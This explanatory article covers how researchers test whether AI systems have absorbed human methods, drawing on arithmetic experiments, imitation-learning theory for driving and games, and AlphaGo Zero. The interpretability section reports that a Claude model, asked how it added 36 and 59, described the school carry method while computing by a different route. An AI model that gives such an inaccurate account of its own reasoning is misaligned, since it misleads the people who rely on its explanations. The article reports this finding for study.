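# Testing whether an AI has absorbed human ways of solving problems

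## What it means for an AI to have absorbed a human method

People can show an AI system how they solve a problem by recording their own actions, writing out worked solutions, giving hints, or describing a procedure in words. The system may do well when it has that help in front of it. Researchers say that it has internalised the method when it can use the method without the help. This definition leaves open where the ability came from, and whether anything inside the machine resembles what goes on in a person who uses the same method.

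Whether an AI has absorbed a human method matters to the people who build and run these systems. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes public libraries of up to about 100,000 "skills", written packages of instructions that AI agents load as they work. The people who maintain such a library need to know which skills a given model no longer needs. The question also matters to anyone who wants to infer how a machine thinks from its performance, since two systems can reach the same answer by quite different methods.

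### From a worked division to a trained model

Suppose a teacher divides 1862 by 16 on paper. Sixteen goes into 18 once and leaves 2. She brings down the 6 to make 26; 16 goes into that once and leaves 10. She brings down the 2 to make 102; 16 goes into that six times and leaves 6. The answer is 116, remainder 6. Her written work is a demonstration, which is a record of someone solving a task.

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a clump of digits) from the text so far. Its weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into a prediction. Training changes the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. When the model works on a particular division problem, the text sets off a pattern of activity inside the network, which is the model's representation of the problem. This pattern may contain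 the running remainder in some coded form, or it may contain nothing a teacher would recognise.

There are two ways to use the teacher's page. A user can paste it into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and add a new division problem below it. The model may then follow the layout and the steps, but its weights don't change, so the next user gets no benefit. Or an engineer can use the page, with others like it, for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and afterwards the model can attempt a new division problem without an example in the prompt.

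Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a form of imitation learning, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines as learning how to act from the recorded behaviour of a proficient "expert", who may be a person or a program. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model sees a half-finished division, for example, and learns to predict the expert's next step. Reinforcement learning works without demonstrations. The model tries divisions, a checker rewards correct remainders, and whatever steps led to a reward become more likely, whether or not they are the steps taught in school.

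In distillation, the examples come from another network, and the learner copies more than the chosen action. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis illustrate the difference with a car at a crossroads. An imitation learner gets only the label "turn right", while a distillation student gets the teacher's confidence in each option, say 80 per cent for right and 20 per cent for left, and trains to match it. The teacher and student can be the same model, as in context distillation, which trains a model to behave the same way without certain prompt text as it did with it.

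The division of 1862 by 16 comes from an early experiment of this sort. Recchia (2021), in *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, fine-tuned the smallest version (125 million weights) of GPT-Neo, a freely available language model, on 200 step-by-step demonstrations of long division. The model then had to produce the steps itself for new questions. It gave the correct remainder for 81.8 and 85.4 per cent of the questions in two test sets of 500. When fine-tuned on questions and answers without the steps, the same model was correct on only 1.8 and 2.6 per cent. Earlier researchers had trained a network on two million question-and-answer pairs for this task, and it answered less than 40 per cent correctly.

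When Recchia's demonstrations recorded only what the demonstrator wrote, and where, the model scored 1.0 and 2.8 per cent. Scores rose to 60.2 and 66.8 per cent when the record also showed which digits the demonstrator looked at before each step, and adding short remarks such as "carry the 1" brought the rest of the improvement. So a finished page of long division leaves out much of the method. However, all 200 demonstrations came from a script that followed the procedure people learn at school, not from people. Recchia warns that the approach might work less well with real human demonstrations because they vary.

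### Three claims that people run together

A reader might draw three separate claims from a score like Recchia's: that the system can do the task, that it represents the problem as people do, and that it got the ability from people. A pocket calculator shows that the first and third can be true without the second. It divides better than any pupil, and human engineers designed its entire procedure, but its binary circuits have little in common with a child's idea of a remainder.

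Recchia kept the test questions out of the training set, so the model could not have learned their answers during fine-tuning, and it still got about four in five right. This is good evidence that the model could do divisions of this kind, with numbers of up to eight digits, but it is little evidence of what happened inside the network. The written steps are not conclusive evidence of that either, and Recchia cautions against reading them as a true account of how the model arrived at its answer.

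Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear case of a model describing steps that differ from its computation. When one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59 without writing out its working, one path in the network estimates the total while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Anthropic also acknowledges that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

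A model's method can also resemble a human one only in part. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a model that learned to multiply long numbers through implicit chain-of-thought, a kind of training that starts with written steps and gradually removes them. The model stores and retrieves the products of pairs of digits, much as a pupil writes them down in rows, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lacks this structure. But the implicit chain-of-thought model represents the digits themselves as combinations of waves (a Fourier basis), which is not how people are taught to multiply.

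Finding out whether a model's method came from people requires comparing it with the same model trained without the human material. Recchia's answers-only version provides this comparison, and the gap of roughly 80 points is strong evidence that the demonstrations supplied something the model could not get from 200 answers. A resemblance between model and person is much weaker evidence, because the task itself can produce it. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained small networks on arithmetic and found that they mastered simple parts before hard ones, as children do, and that strategies which help human learners also raised the networks' accuracy. The paper concludes that such models may share cognitive processes with people. But the networks learned the units digit of a sum first, and almost any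 learner would find that digit easiest because it is the only one that never depends on a carry. The finding therefore fits about equally well whether or not the networks share processes with people.

### Scores with the help and without it

The most common test of internalisation compares a model's score on a set of tasks with human help (the aided score) to its score on the same tasks without that help (the unaided score). The gain is the aided score minus the unaided score, which Wang and colleagues write as A − U. They run the model several times in each condition and average the share of test items it passes, counting only the items that call for what the help teaches.

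Before training, a model might solve three of ten new division problems alone and seven when the prompt contains the teacher's worked example. An engineer then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations and tests it with and without the example on fresh problems of the same difficulty.

| | Unaided | Aided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| After training | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 |

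Before training, the model solves three problems alone and seven with the worked example. After training, it solves seven either way. The increase in the unaided score matters more than the example's lack of effect, because a model that solved only three problems either way would also gain nothing from the example. Real results can look much like the table. *SKILL0* (2026), a training scheme that removes written skills from the prompt in stages, ended with a score of 86.3 on simulated household tasks with the skills and 87.9 without them.

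Ten problems would be far too few in practice. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, estimates that a score from 25 problems is uncertain by about 19 percentage points in either direction, and went on to test with 4,000. A reader also needs to know exactly what the experimenter withheld. Recchia's model had no demonstration at test time, but it could write out its steps, and a monitoring program corrected it when it misread a digit it had written earlier. "Unaided" there means only that the model had no worked example.

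### Other kinds of evidence

The two scores show what a model can do and whether the help still makes a difference. Researchers need other evidence for the claims about representation and origin.

One approach tests whether human data speeds up later learning. Kasliwal trained very small language models on Wikipedia text for different lengths of time and then gave them all the same arithmetic lessons. Models with only ten steps of language training scored at most 2 per cent, while those with 20,000 steps scored up to 36 per cent. Encyclopedia articles teach little arithmetic, and Kasliwal interprets the outputs as showing that the language training helped the models keep to the format of a worked solution. A head start shows that human data helped, but a further experiment is needed to identify what the models learned from it.

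Another approach is to examine a network's internal activity. Researchers can train a probe, a simple predictor that reads a given concept off that activity, such as whether a column in an addition produces a carry. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. A stronger test is to alter the activity and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal concept of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

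Results on the carry conflict. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that in small networks trained on arithmetic, switching the deciding carry inside the network flips exactly the answer digit that depends on it, while control changes have no such effect. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried the same thing on Olmo-3-7B, a general language model with about seven billion weights. Probes could read the carry there too. But when Dalton replaced the relevant activity with activity from a problem with the opposite carry, the model never gave the complete answer that the school method predicts in any of 64 trials. A more elaborate technique, which learns what part of the activity to swap, produced that answer in at most 12.5 per cent of cases. Dalton notes that the interventions may have missed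 the right place or form. Still, the probes show only that the carry can be read from the model's activity, and no one has yet shown that the model uses it.

Researchers also compare models' errors and choices with people's. People who add in columns sometimes forget to carry or misalign the numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 and earlier additions of up to 100 digits and asked for the answer alone. Those two mistakes accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits before passing them to the model. Children don't have this problem, and Bie and colleagues call the overall pattern "neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional".

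Another test is to change the problem. Someone who has learned long division can use it with a larger divisor. Kasliwal taught the tiny models the school procedure digit by digit, and the better of two designs got 86.7 per cent of divisions right with one-digit divisors but only 9.4 per cent with two-digit divisors. Addition broke down more sharply. After training on numbers of up to three digits, the model got 93 per cent of new sums of that size right, but none of 486 sums with four-digit numbers. The method seems not to have extended beyond the range of the training examples. Kasliwal points out another possible explanation for the four-digit failures. The models received many short numbers as a single token but four-digit numbers in irregular pieces, so the unfamiliar format may have caused as much trouble as the unfamiliar arithmetic. Repeating the experiment with one token per digit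 would help separate the two explanations, as would training each design more than once, which Kasliwal lacked the resources to do.

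## Driving and robot control: what a learner cannot copy by watching

Kasliwal's small arithmetic models failed on sums longer than those in their training data. A car that learns from a human driver can meet unfamiliar cases much sooner, because its own steering determines what its camera shows next. If it drifts towards the kerb, the camera shows a view that the human never recorded, because the human never drifted.

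Engineers have trained networks on human driving for nearly forty years. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the earliest successes. It turned a 30-by-32-pixel camera image into a driving action through a hidden layer of five units. Osa and colleagues explain that the approach is attractive because experts can often demonstrate a task they could not program.

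An engineer can test such a network on a recording or on the road. On a recording, the engineer counts how often the network picks the same action as the human driver. This score overstates how well the network drives, because whatever the network picks, the next frame shows the car where the human put it, in the middle of the lane. It is close to an aided score, with the driver helping in every frame. Letting the network drive gives the unaided score, which can be far worse.

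### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010) explained why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Most machine learning theory assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption fails for a network that drives, because each action affects the situations that follow. They showed that, as a result, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

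Take a task of T steps in which each step costs something between 0 and 1. On the demonstrator's recordings, the learner picks a different action at a fraction e of the steps. For simplicity, let the demonstrator always act the same way in the same situation. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in exactly the situations the demonstrator would have been in, so the error rate e still applies.
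2. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Te.
3. After a mistake, the learner may be in situations that the demonstrator never met, where e is no guide. At worst, it loses every remaining step, which is at most T steps.
4. The expected extra cost is at most Te × T, or eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner agrees with the demonstrator 99.9 per cent of the time. It makes a mistake in at most 10 per cent of runs and loses at most 100 steps in each of those, so the average loss is at most 10 steps per run. If each mistake lost only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be 0.1 steps per run.

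Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach the full bound. This requires the errors to come early. Suppose the learner errs on the first step in one run out of ten and makes no other mistakes on the demonstrator's recordings. Its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001, and if it never gets back on course, it loses an average of 10 steps per run. Errors spread evenly over the run do about half as much damage. The table gives the expected number of lost steps for an error rate of 0.001.

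| Length of task (T) | Each mistake costs one step | Even errors, no recovery | Upper bound (eT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the loss for a learner that cannot recover from mistakes. At five steering decisions a second, a thousand steps take only a little over three minutes.

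The same problem occurs when a model predicts sequences. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item from the one before. The model errs once in a thousand predictions if it is always given the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous output instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100.

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

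Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The demonstrator first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner performs the task itself, and the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the learner gets into. These corrections join the original recording, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. The learner's wrong actions determine which situations the demonstrator has to label, but they never enter the collection as examples to copy.

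We can see why this helps by comparing a run in which the learner takes all T steps with one in which the demonstrator takes over for the last step, then comparing that run with one in which the demonstrator takes the last two, and so on until the demonstrator performs the whole task. Each comparison changes who acts at a single step, and the demonstrator handles everything after it. The change matters only if the two would have chosen differently at that step. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total loss when the demonstrator takes over straight after it, and the learner's error rate is e in the situations it reaches by acting on its own, then the T comparisons add up to an extra loss of at most uTe.

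In the running example, the loss is 0.1 steps when u = 1 and 0.5 steps when a mistake takes five steps to correct. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, the mistake can't be corrected, so u is close to 100 and the bound is back to 10.

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because e is the error rate on the demonstrator's situations in the quadratic bound but on the learner's own situations in the linear bound. The learner's situations are more varied and may be harder to get right, and DAgger cannot guarantee an error rate of 0.001 on them. It guarantees only that some version of the learner comes close to the best that a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) could have done on all the situations collected. That guarantee requires a suitable training method and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT.

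Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a person as the demonstrator. The controller was very simple, a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image. The track floats in space, and they counted how many times the kart fell off per lap. When the controller trained only on the person's laps, adding more laps made no difference, because they were nearly all alike and gave no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart hardly ever fell after five rounds of training, each with one lap of about 1,000 decisions, and it never fell after 15 rounds. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which picks at random from a mixture of policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

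The driver surely knew how to recover from a slide but never had to during the recorded laps. The experiment used the same track for training and testing, so it is evidence that the controller learned to stay on that track, not that it learned to race.

In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no example of what to do right next to one. DAgger's best version covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. DAgger helped much less in a handwriting task, where the learner's output affected only one part of its input, the guess at the previous letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6 per cent with ordinary training to 85.5 per cent with DAgger. A smaller gain is what one would expect if the damage comes from the learner's influence on its own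 inputs.

### When the quadratic cost disappears

DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training, which is expensive or impossible for many tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a learner can often avoid the quadratic growth in error using recordings alone, when engineers train it with a method that most of them already use.

The quadratic bound still holds, but Foster and colleagues revised the estimate of how the error rate e changes as tasks get longer. The older analysis is for training that simply counts wrong predictions. With n demonstrations, it guarantees an error rate per step of at most about C/n, where C depends on how many different policies the network could represent. Longer demonstrations don't improve this guarantee. Substituting C/n for e in the bound gives a loss of about CT²/n, so a task ten times as long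 needs a hundred times as many demonstrations to keep the loss below a fixed number of steps.

In practice, most networks train on the logarithmic loss instead. The network assigns a probability to every possible action, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. The penalty is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The penalties over a run add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstrator's whole sequence of choices, so training on this loss fits complete runs. Foster and colleagues show that the chance of the learner departing from the demonstrator anywhere in a run is at most about C/n, however long the run is. Since a departure can affect at most T steps, the expected number of affected steps is at most about CT/n.

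Their proof uses the fact that the learner and the demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree. So the chance that the learner goes wrong when it acts alone equals the chance that it would have chosen differently somewhere along the demonstrator's path. Researchers can estimate this chance from recordings alone.

If the learner departs from the demonstrator in one run out of ten on both 100-step and 1,000-step tasks, its error rate per step is about 0.001 on the short task and 0.0001 on the long one. The bound of eT² then gives 10 and 100 lost steps. This is a tenfold increase for a task ten times as long, whereas the bound would grow a hundredfold if the error rate per step stayed the same.

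The result requires the learner to use the same weights at every step, as nearly all modern systems do, and the demonstrator to be consistent. If each step has its own policy, the quadratic growth returns, but DAgger can reduce it. If the demonstrator's choices vary in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of T, and Foster and colleagues prove that live correction doesn't help in the worst case. The number grows only in proportion to T when no single action makes much difference to the outcome.

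The network must also be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. If even the best version of the network errs on a small share of steps, the older kind of training can again produce a shortfall in performance that grows with the square of T. The logarithmic loss avoids this only if the network comes close to the demonstrator by a stricter measure that compares the probabilities of whole runs.

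Foster and colleagues designed their experiments to meet these conditions. Each demonstrator was a neural network, and the imitator had the same architecture with fresh weights. On a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between the imitator's performance and the demonstrator's stayed about the same or shrank slightly as the runs got longer. The gap grew in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrator's policy, which needed a more complex network as the strings got longer.

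Human drivers aren't consistent, and no one can say in advance whether a given network could represent what they do. So the result shows that the length of a task is not in itself the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that recordings of people will be enough. Foster and colleagues also describe cases in which live correction has a different advantage. In one, which they admit is somewhat contrived, the demonstrator's first move is very intricate, but a bad first move is easy to repair at the second step. A learner with only recordings has to copy the intricate move, while a learner with live correction can get it wrong and learn the repair.

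### Acting on information the learner lacks

So far, the learner has had everything it needed to choose the right action. In practice, the demonstrator often has privileged information, meaning information the learner will lack when it acts. The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The learner had only features of the screen image, yet it did fairly well. In other cases, this kind of advantage makes successful imitation impossible.

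Causal confusion can arise even when the learner has access to everything the demonstrator saw. The learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. Suppose a dashboard lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes and is visible in the recording. Since braking lasts for many frames, a network that brakes whenever the lamp is on will be right on nearly every recorded frame. On the road, the lamp stays dark until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking. DAgger would help because the demonstrator would label frames with a dark lamp and a close obstacle as "brake", and the lamp would stop being a reliable cue.

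Missing information can lead to the same confusion. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drivers who react to car horns and screeching tyres. A self-driving car without a microphone might wrongly link those reactions to something in the camera image.

An unobserved confounder is a factor that influences both an action and its outcome but that the learner cannot observe. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) use the example of drone footage of a motorway to illustrate the damage such a factor can do. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions, but it does not show the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches.

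In their simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. The correct action is 1 when the state of the road and the tail light have the same value, and 0 when they differ. The driver sees both and always earns a reward of 1. In the footage, the driver chooses each action half the time, whatever the state of the road. A learner that copies these frequencies perfectly therefore chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. More footage would only make its estimate of the frequencies more precise.

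Zhang and colleagues then give an exact condition for when imitation is possible. It starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. To apply the condition:

1. Delete every arrow that leads out of the action. Any connection that remains between the action and the outcome comes from somewhere else, such as a common cause.
2. Look for a set of quantities, all of them available to the learner, that blocks every remaining connection once their values are known.
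3. If there is such a set, the learner should copy how often the demonstrator takes each action for each combination of those values. It will then match the demonstrator's results.
4. If there is no such set, no single policy matches the demonstrator in every situation that fits the diagram.

In the motorway example, the tail light influences both the driver's action and the outcome, and nothing in the footage blocks this connection. If the tail light influenced the driver but had no effect of its own on the outcome, the connection would disappear, and the learner could match the driver's results without ever seeing a tail light. The diagram therefore shows when privileged information is harmless. Zhang and colleagues add that when the diagram alone rules imitation out, particular patterns in the data can still make it possible.

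The condition concerns only results. A learner that meets it may do exactly as well as the driver while using different information, which is another reason not to infer a shared method from equal scores.

Sometimes the learner can get the missing information in another way. In one of Kumor and colleagues' examples, a driver looks ahead and listens for horns from cars behind and to the side. The learner cannot hear but has cameras facing all three directions, so it can work out from the images when a horn would sound. It earns 1, the same as the driver. Without the side camera, no policy earns more than 0.5.

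#### A two-step example

Tasks with several actions pose another problem, which Kumor and colleagues demonstrate with a small puzzle. Two hidden values, A and B, are each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. The demonstrator sees A and chooses it as the first action. A signal then appears, with value 0 if A and B are equal and 1 if they differ. The demonstrator copies the signal as the second action. The reward is 1 if the two actions match when B is 0 or differ when B is 1, and 0 otherwise.

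| A | B | Signal | Demonstrator's actions | To earn 1, the actions must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | match |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, then 0 | differ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, then 1 | differ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, then 1 | match |

The demonstrator earns 1 in every row. The imitator sees the signal but neither A nor B. Whether the signal is 0 or 1, the actions must match in one of two equally likely cases and differ in the other. Any policy the imitator follows is therefore right half the time and earns 0.5.

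The puzzle is deceptive because the second action looks easy to imitate. If the demonstrator took the first action and the imitator took only the second, copying the signal would earn 1 every time, because the demonstrator's first action carries the value of A. When the imitator takes the first action itself, that information is lost. Checking each action as if the demonstrator had taken the earlier ones therefore gives the wrong answer.

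Kumor and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the last action. They check that action, replace the demonstrator's rule for it with the imitator's, and then check the action before it in the altered diagram. Their condition also allows for an action that the imitator cannot copy, as long as the imitator's later actions cancel any effect on the outcome.

The drop from 1 to 0.5 comes from puzzles built to make the hidden value decisive. On a real road, the distance and speed of the car in front reveal much of what its tail light would, so the loss would probably be smaller. Using the condition also requires a causal diagram, and an engineer who leaves out an arrow can get the wrong answer. Still, the condition suggests either giving the learner a substitute for the missing information or having the demonstrator act only on what the learner will have. Researchers in end-to-end driving,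 where a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions, now treat the mismatch between learner and expert as a distinct problem, and *LEAD* (2025) explicitly aims to reduce it.

### Learning from video without actions

Video presents a different difficulty because it shows how a situation changed but not what the person did to change it. For example, overhead footage may show a car slowing down but not whether the driver braked or just lifted a foot off the accelerator. A written mathematics solution that skips steps leaves a similar gap.

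Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, list several reasons why actions go unrecorded. Detectors may be unable to pick out a person's actions. Privacy rules may allow recording changes in the environment but not what each individual did. Recording actions may also cost too much. Ordinary behaviour cloning can't use such data, because there is no action for the network to predict.

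Their method fills in the missing actions using the learner's own practice. As the learner practices, it records which action led from one situation to the next. When the expert's record shows a similar change, the learner infers that the expert took the same action. For example, if the expert moves one square to the right on a grid, and the learner has found that the action "right" produces this change, it can fill in "right" for the expert.

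This fails when the learner can't make the expert's moves. A learner that can only move diagonally can't move one square to the right, but it can move up and to the right, then down and to the right, and rejoin the expert's path two squares further on. An extension of the method searches for such detours. The problem is common in robotics. For example, a surgeon's hands can do things that a surgical robot cannot.

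The learner also receives rewards for its performance, and the method keeps estimating whether it would do better to follow the expert or its own experience. It can therefore outperform a mediocre expert, which pure imitation cannot do. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report scores up to 130 per cent higher than those of a deep Q-network, a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses no expert data. When the learner and the expert had different actions available, learning was up to 64 per cent faster than with the comparison methods.

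The comparison with the deep Q-network shows what the expert's record added, but the "up to" figures are the best results across several environments, not typical ones. The method also depends on substantial assumptions. In the basic version, the learner can fully observe the expert's situation, has the same actions available and pursues the same goal. The learner needs somewhere to practise, so these results are weak evidence of what a system could learn from video alone.

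### Watching an expert correct a novice

DAgger gets its examples of recovery by asking an expert to correct the learner's own mistakes. Recordings of people often already contain corrections, such as when an experienced programmer helps a beginner on a public forum. In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (April 2026) tested whether a model can learn to recover by watching someone else's mistakes.

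The task was to cross a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Reaching the goal added 100 points, each ordinary move subtracted 1, and each move into a hazardous square subtracted 20. Each grid had between one and four hazardous rectangles, with sides of three to six squares. The "expert" was a planning program that always took the best route. The "novice" was a program that had the goal's location but ignored the hazards. If the novice spent two consecutive moves in a hazardous area, the expert took over and completed the route.

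Yu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these routes one move at a time. The models received no map, only the start, the goal and a sequence of squares and moves. For each of ten grids, the researchers trained one model on 100,000 expert routes and another on 100,000 routes in which the expert corrected the novice where necessary.

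Each test used 320 start and goal pairs that were not in the training data. Both kinds of model did well on safe routes, where the novice would have met no hazard. On hazardous routes, where the novice would have walked into a hazard, the models trained on expert routes generally avoided it. The models trained on corrections reached the goal but walked through the hazards, as the novice did.

The result reversed when the route started inside a hazardous area. The models trained on expert routes failed to produce valid paths. The models trained on corrections sometimes found the best path and more often found a valid one, even though none of their training routes had started in a hazardous square.

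The comparison with DAgger explains why Yu and colleagues' models failed on hazardous routes. DAgger collects situations that a learner gets into by mistake, but pairs each one with the expert's action. Yu and colleagues trained their models on the whole sequence, including the novice's wrong moves, without marking where the expert had taken over, so the models learned to make the mistakes as well as recover from them.

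In the next experiment, the researchers put a "novice" label before the novice's moves and an "expert" label before the expert's, including those after a takeover. To the models, the words only distinguished two kinds of agent. At test time, the researchers could put the expert label at the start of a route to ask for expert behaviour.

The labels helped most when pure expert routes were scarce. When 500 of the 100,000 training routes (0.5 per cent) were expert routes, models trained with labels found the best path on hazardous routes about 30 per cent of the time on average, while models trained without labels almost never did. The success rate of the unlabelled models generally rose in proportion to the share of expert routes in their training data.

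But the 30 per cent score depended on having the expert label in the prompt. When Yu and colleagues left the label out at test time, the models trained with labels failed entirely. By the definition used here, those models had not internalised the expert's route-finding, because they could use it only with a cue. Hiding some of the labels during training let the models work without the cue, but only as well as models trained without labels, with a success rate in proportion to the share of expert routes. They still did better with the cue.

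Another comparison tested whether the corrections mattered. Yu and colleagues replaced the corrected routes with routes on which the novice's mistakes went uncorrected, and kept the labels and the number of expert routes the same. When expert routes made up 5 per cent of the data or less, the models trained on corrected routes avoided hazards better. Above 5 per cent, there was no difference. Corrected routes were about 6 per cent longer on average, so the researchers repeated the test with 0.5 per cent expert routes and the same total amount of text, and the advantage remained.

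This is good evidence that corrections teach something that uncorrected mistakes don't. The evidence on recovery is harder to interpret. Experts in this task avoid hazardous squares, and each square has its own symbol, so the models trained on expert routes had seen few or no moves from those squares. They may have failed because they had no information about which squares were next to each other, rather than because they lacked a general ability to recover. Training on the novice's uncorrected routes and then testing from hazardous squares would help distinguish these explanations. Yu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of that kind, but report results for it only on hazardous routes.

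The synthetic setting is also unusually simple. The novice has only one fault, and the expert never makes a mistake and always steps in at the same point. Because the novice never improves, the experiment doesn't test what a model might gain from imitating someone who is still learning. Each model was tested on the grid it had trained on, with new starts and goals, so it is unclear whether it would recover on a new map. Yu and colleagues suggest repeating the work with natural conversations, where the person correcting a beginner may be wrong and there may be no reliable label to show who the expert is. They tested what happens when labels are missing, but not when they are false.

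## Chess and Go: human concepts in a system that saw no human games

Every learner in the previous section had a demonstrator. A program can learn a board game without one by playing many games against itself, because the rules determine who has won. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Go programs both with and without human games. Its results help show what a network learns from people and what it learns from the game itself.

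### Learning Go with and without people

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, used one network that learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. Another network learned to predict the winner from a given position. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

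In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its single network takes in the position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. The weights were random at first. Training then repeated these steps:

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have worked out well so far in the search.
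2. Each possible move gets a new probability, according to how often the search tried it. The new probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's first guess did.
3. The program chooses its moves from the new probabilities, plays both sides to the end of the game and records the winner.
4. Training changes the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and its forecast closer to the actual result.

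The better network then guides the next search. Step 4 uses the same logarithmic loss as most imitation learning, so AlphaGo Zero is an imitator too, with its own search as the demonstrator. (Another network could copy the finished program's moves without acquiring this procedure for getting better.)

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

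### What human games still added

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate people, using amateur games from the KGS Go server. They then tested how well each network predicted professional games. In the table, a lower error means a better forecast of the winner.

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in forecasting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
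| Human-trained | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of starting to train. Predicting good players' moves is evidently a different skill from playing well. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but their table shows larger errors for that network.

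A network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time, and a network trained on human games did so only three to five percentage points more often. Most of the human-trained network's agreement with professionals is therefore not evidence of human influence, since a network can reach nearly the same agreement by learning to play well. The gap might have been wider if the human-trained network had learned from professional games instead of amateur ones.

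These results also don't show that human games are useless as a starting point, because the human-trained network never went on to play against itself. AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, learned first from human games and then from self-play. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. However, Master also relied on board features its designers had chosen by hand and on an older way of evaluating positions, so we can't tell from the match whether the human games helped Master or held it back.

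Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes a commentary by the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who wrote that the result suggests systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. The evidence for this is strong in Go, where a computer can play millions of games and each has a definite winner, but many other tasks have no such clear measure of success.

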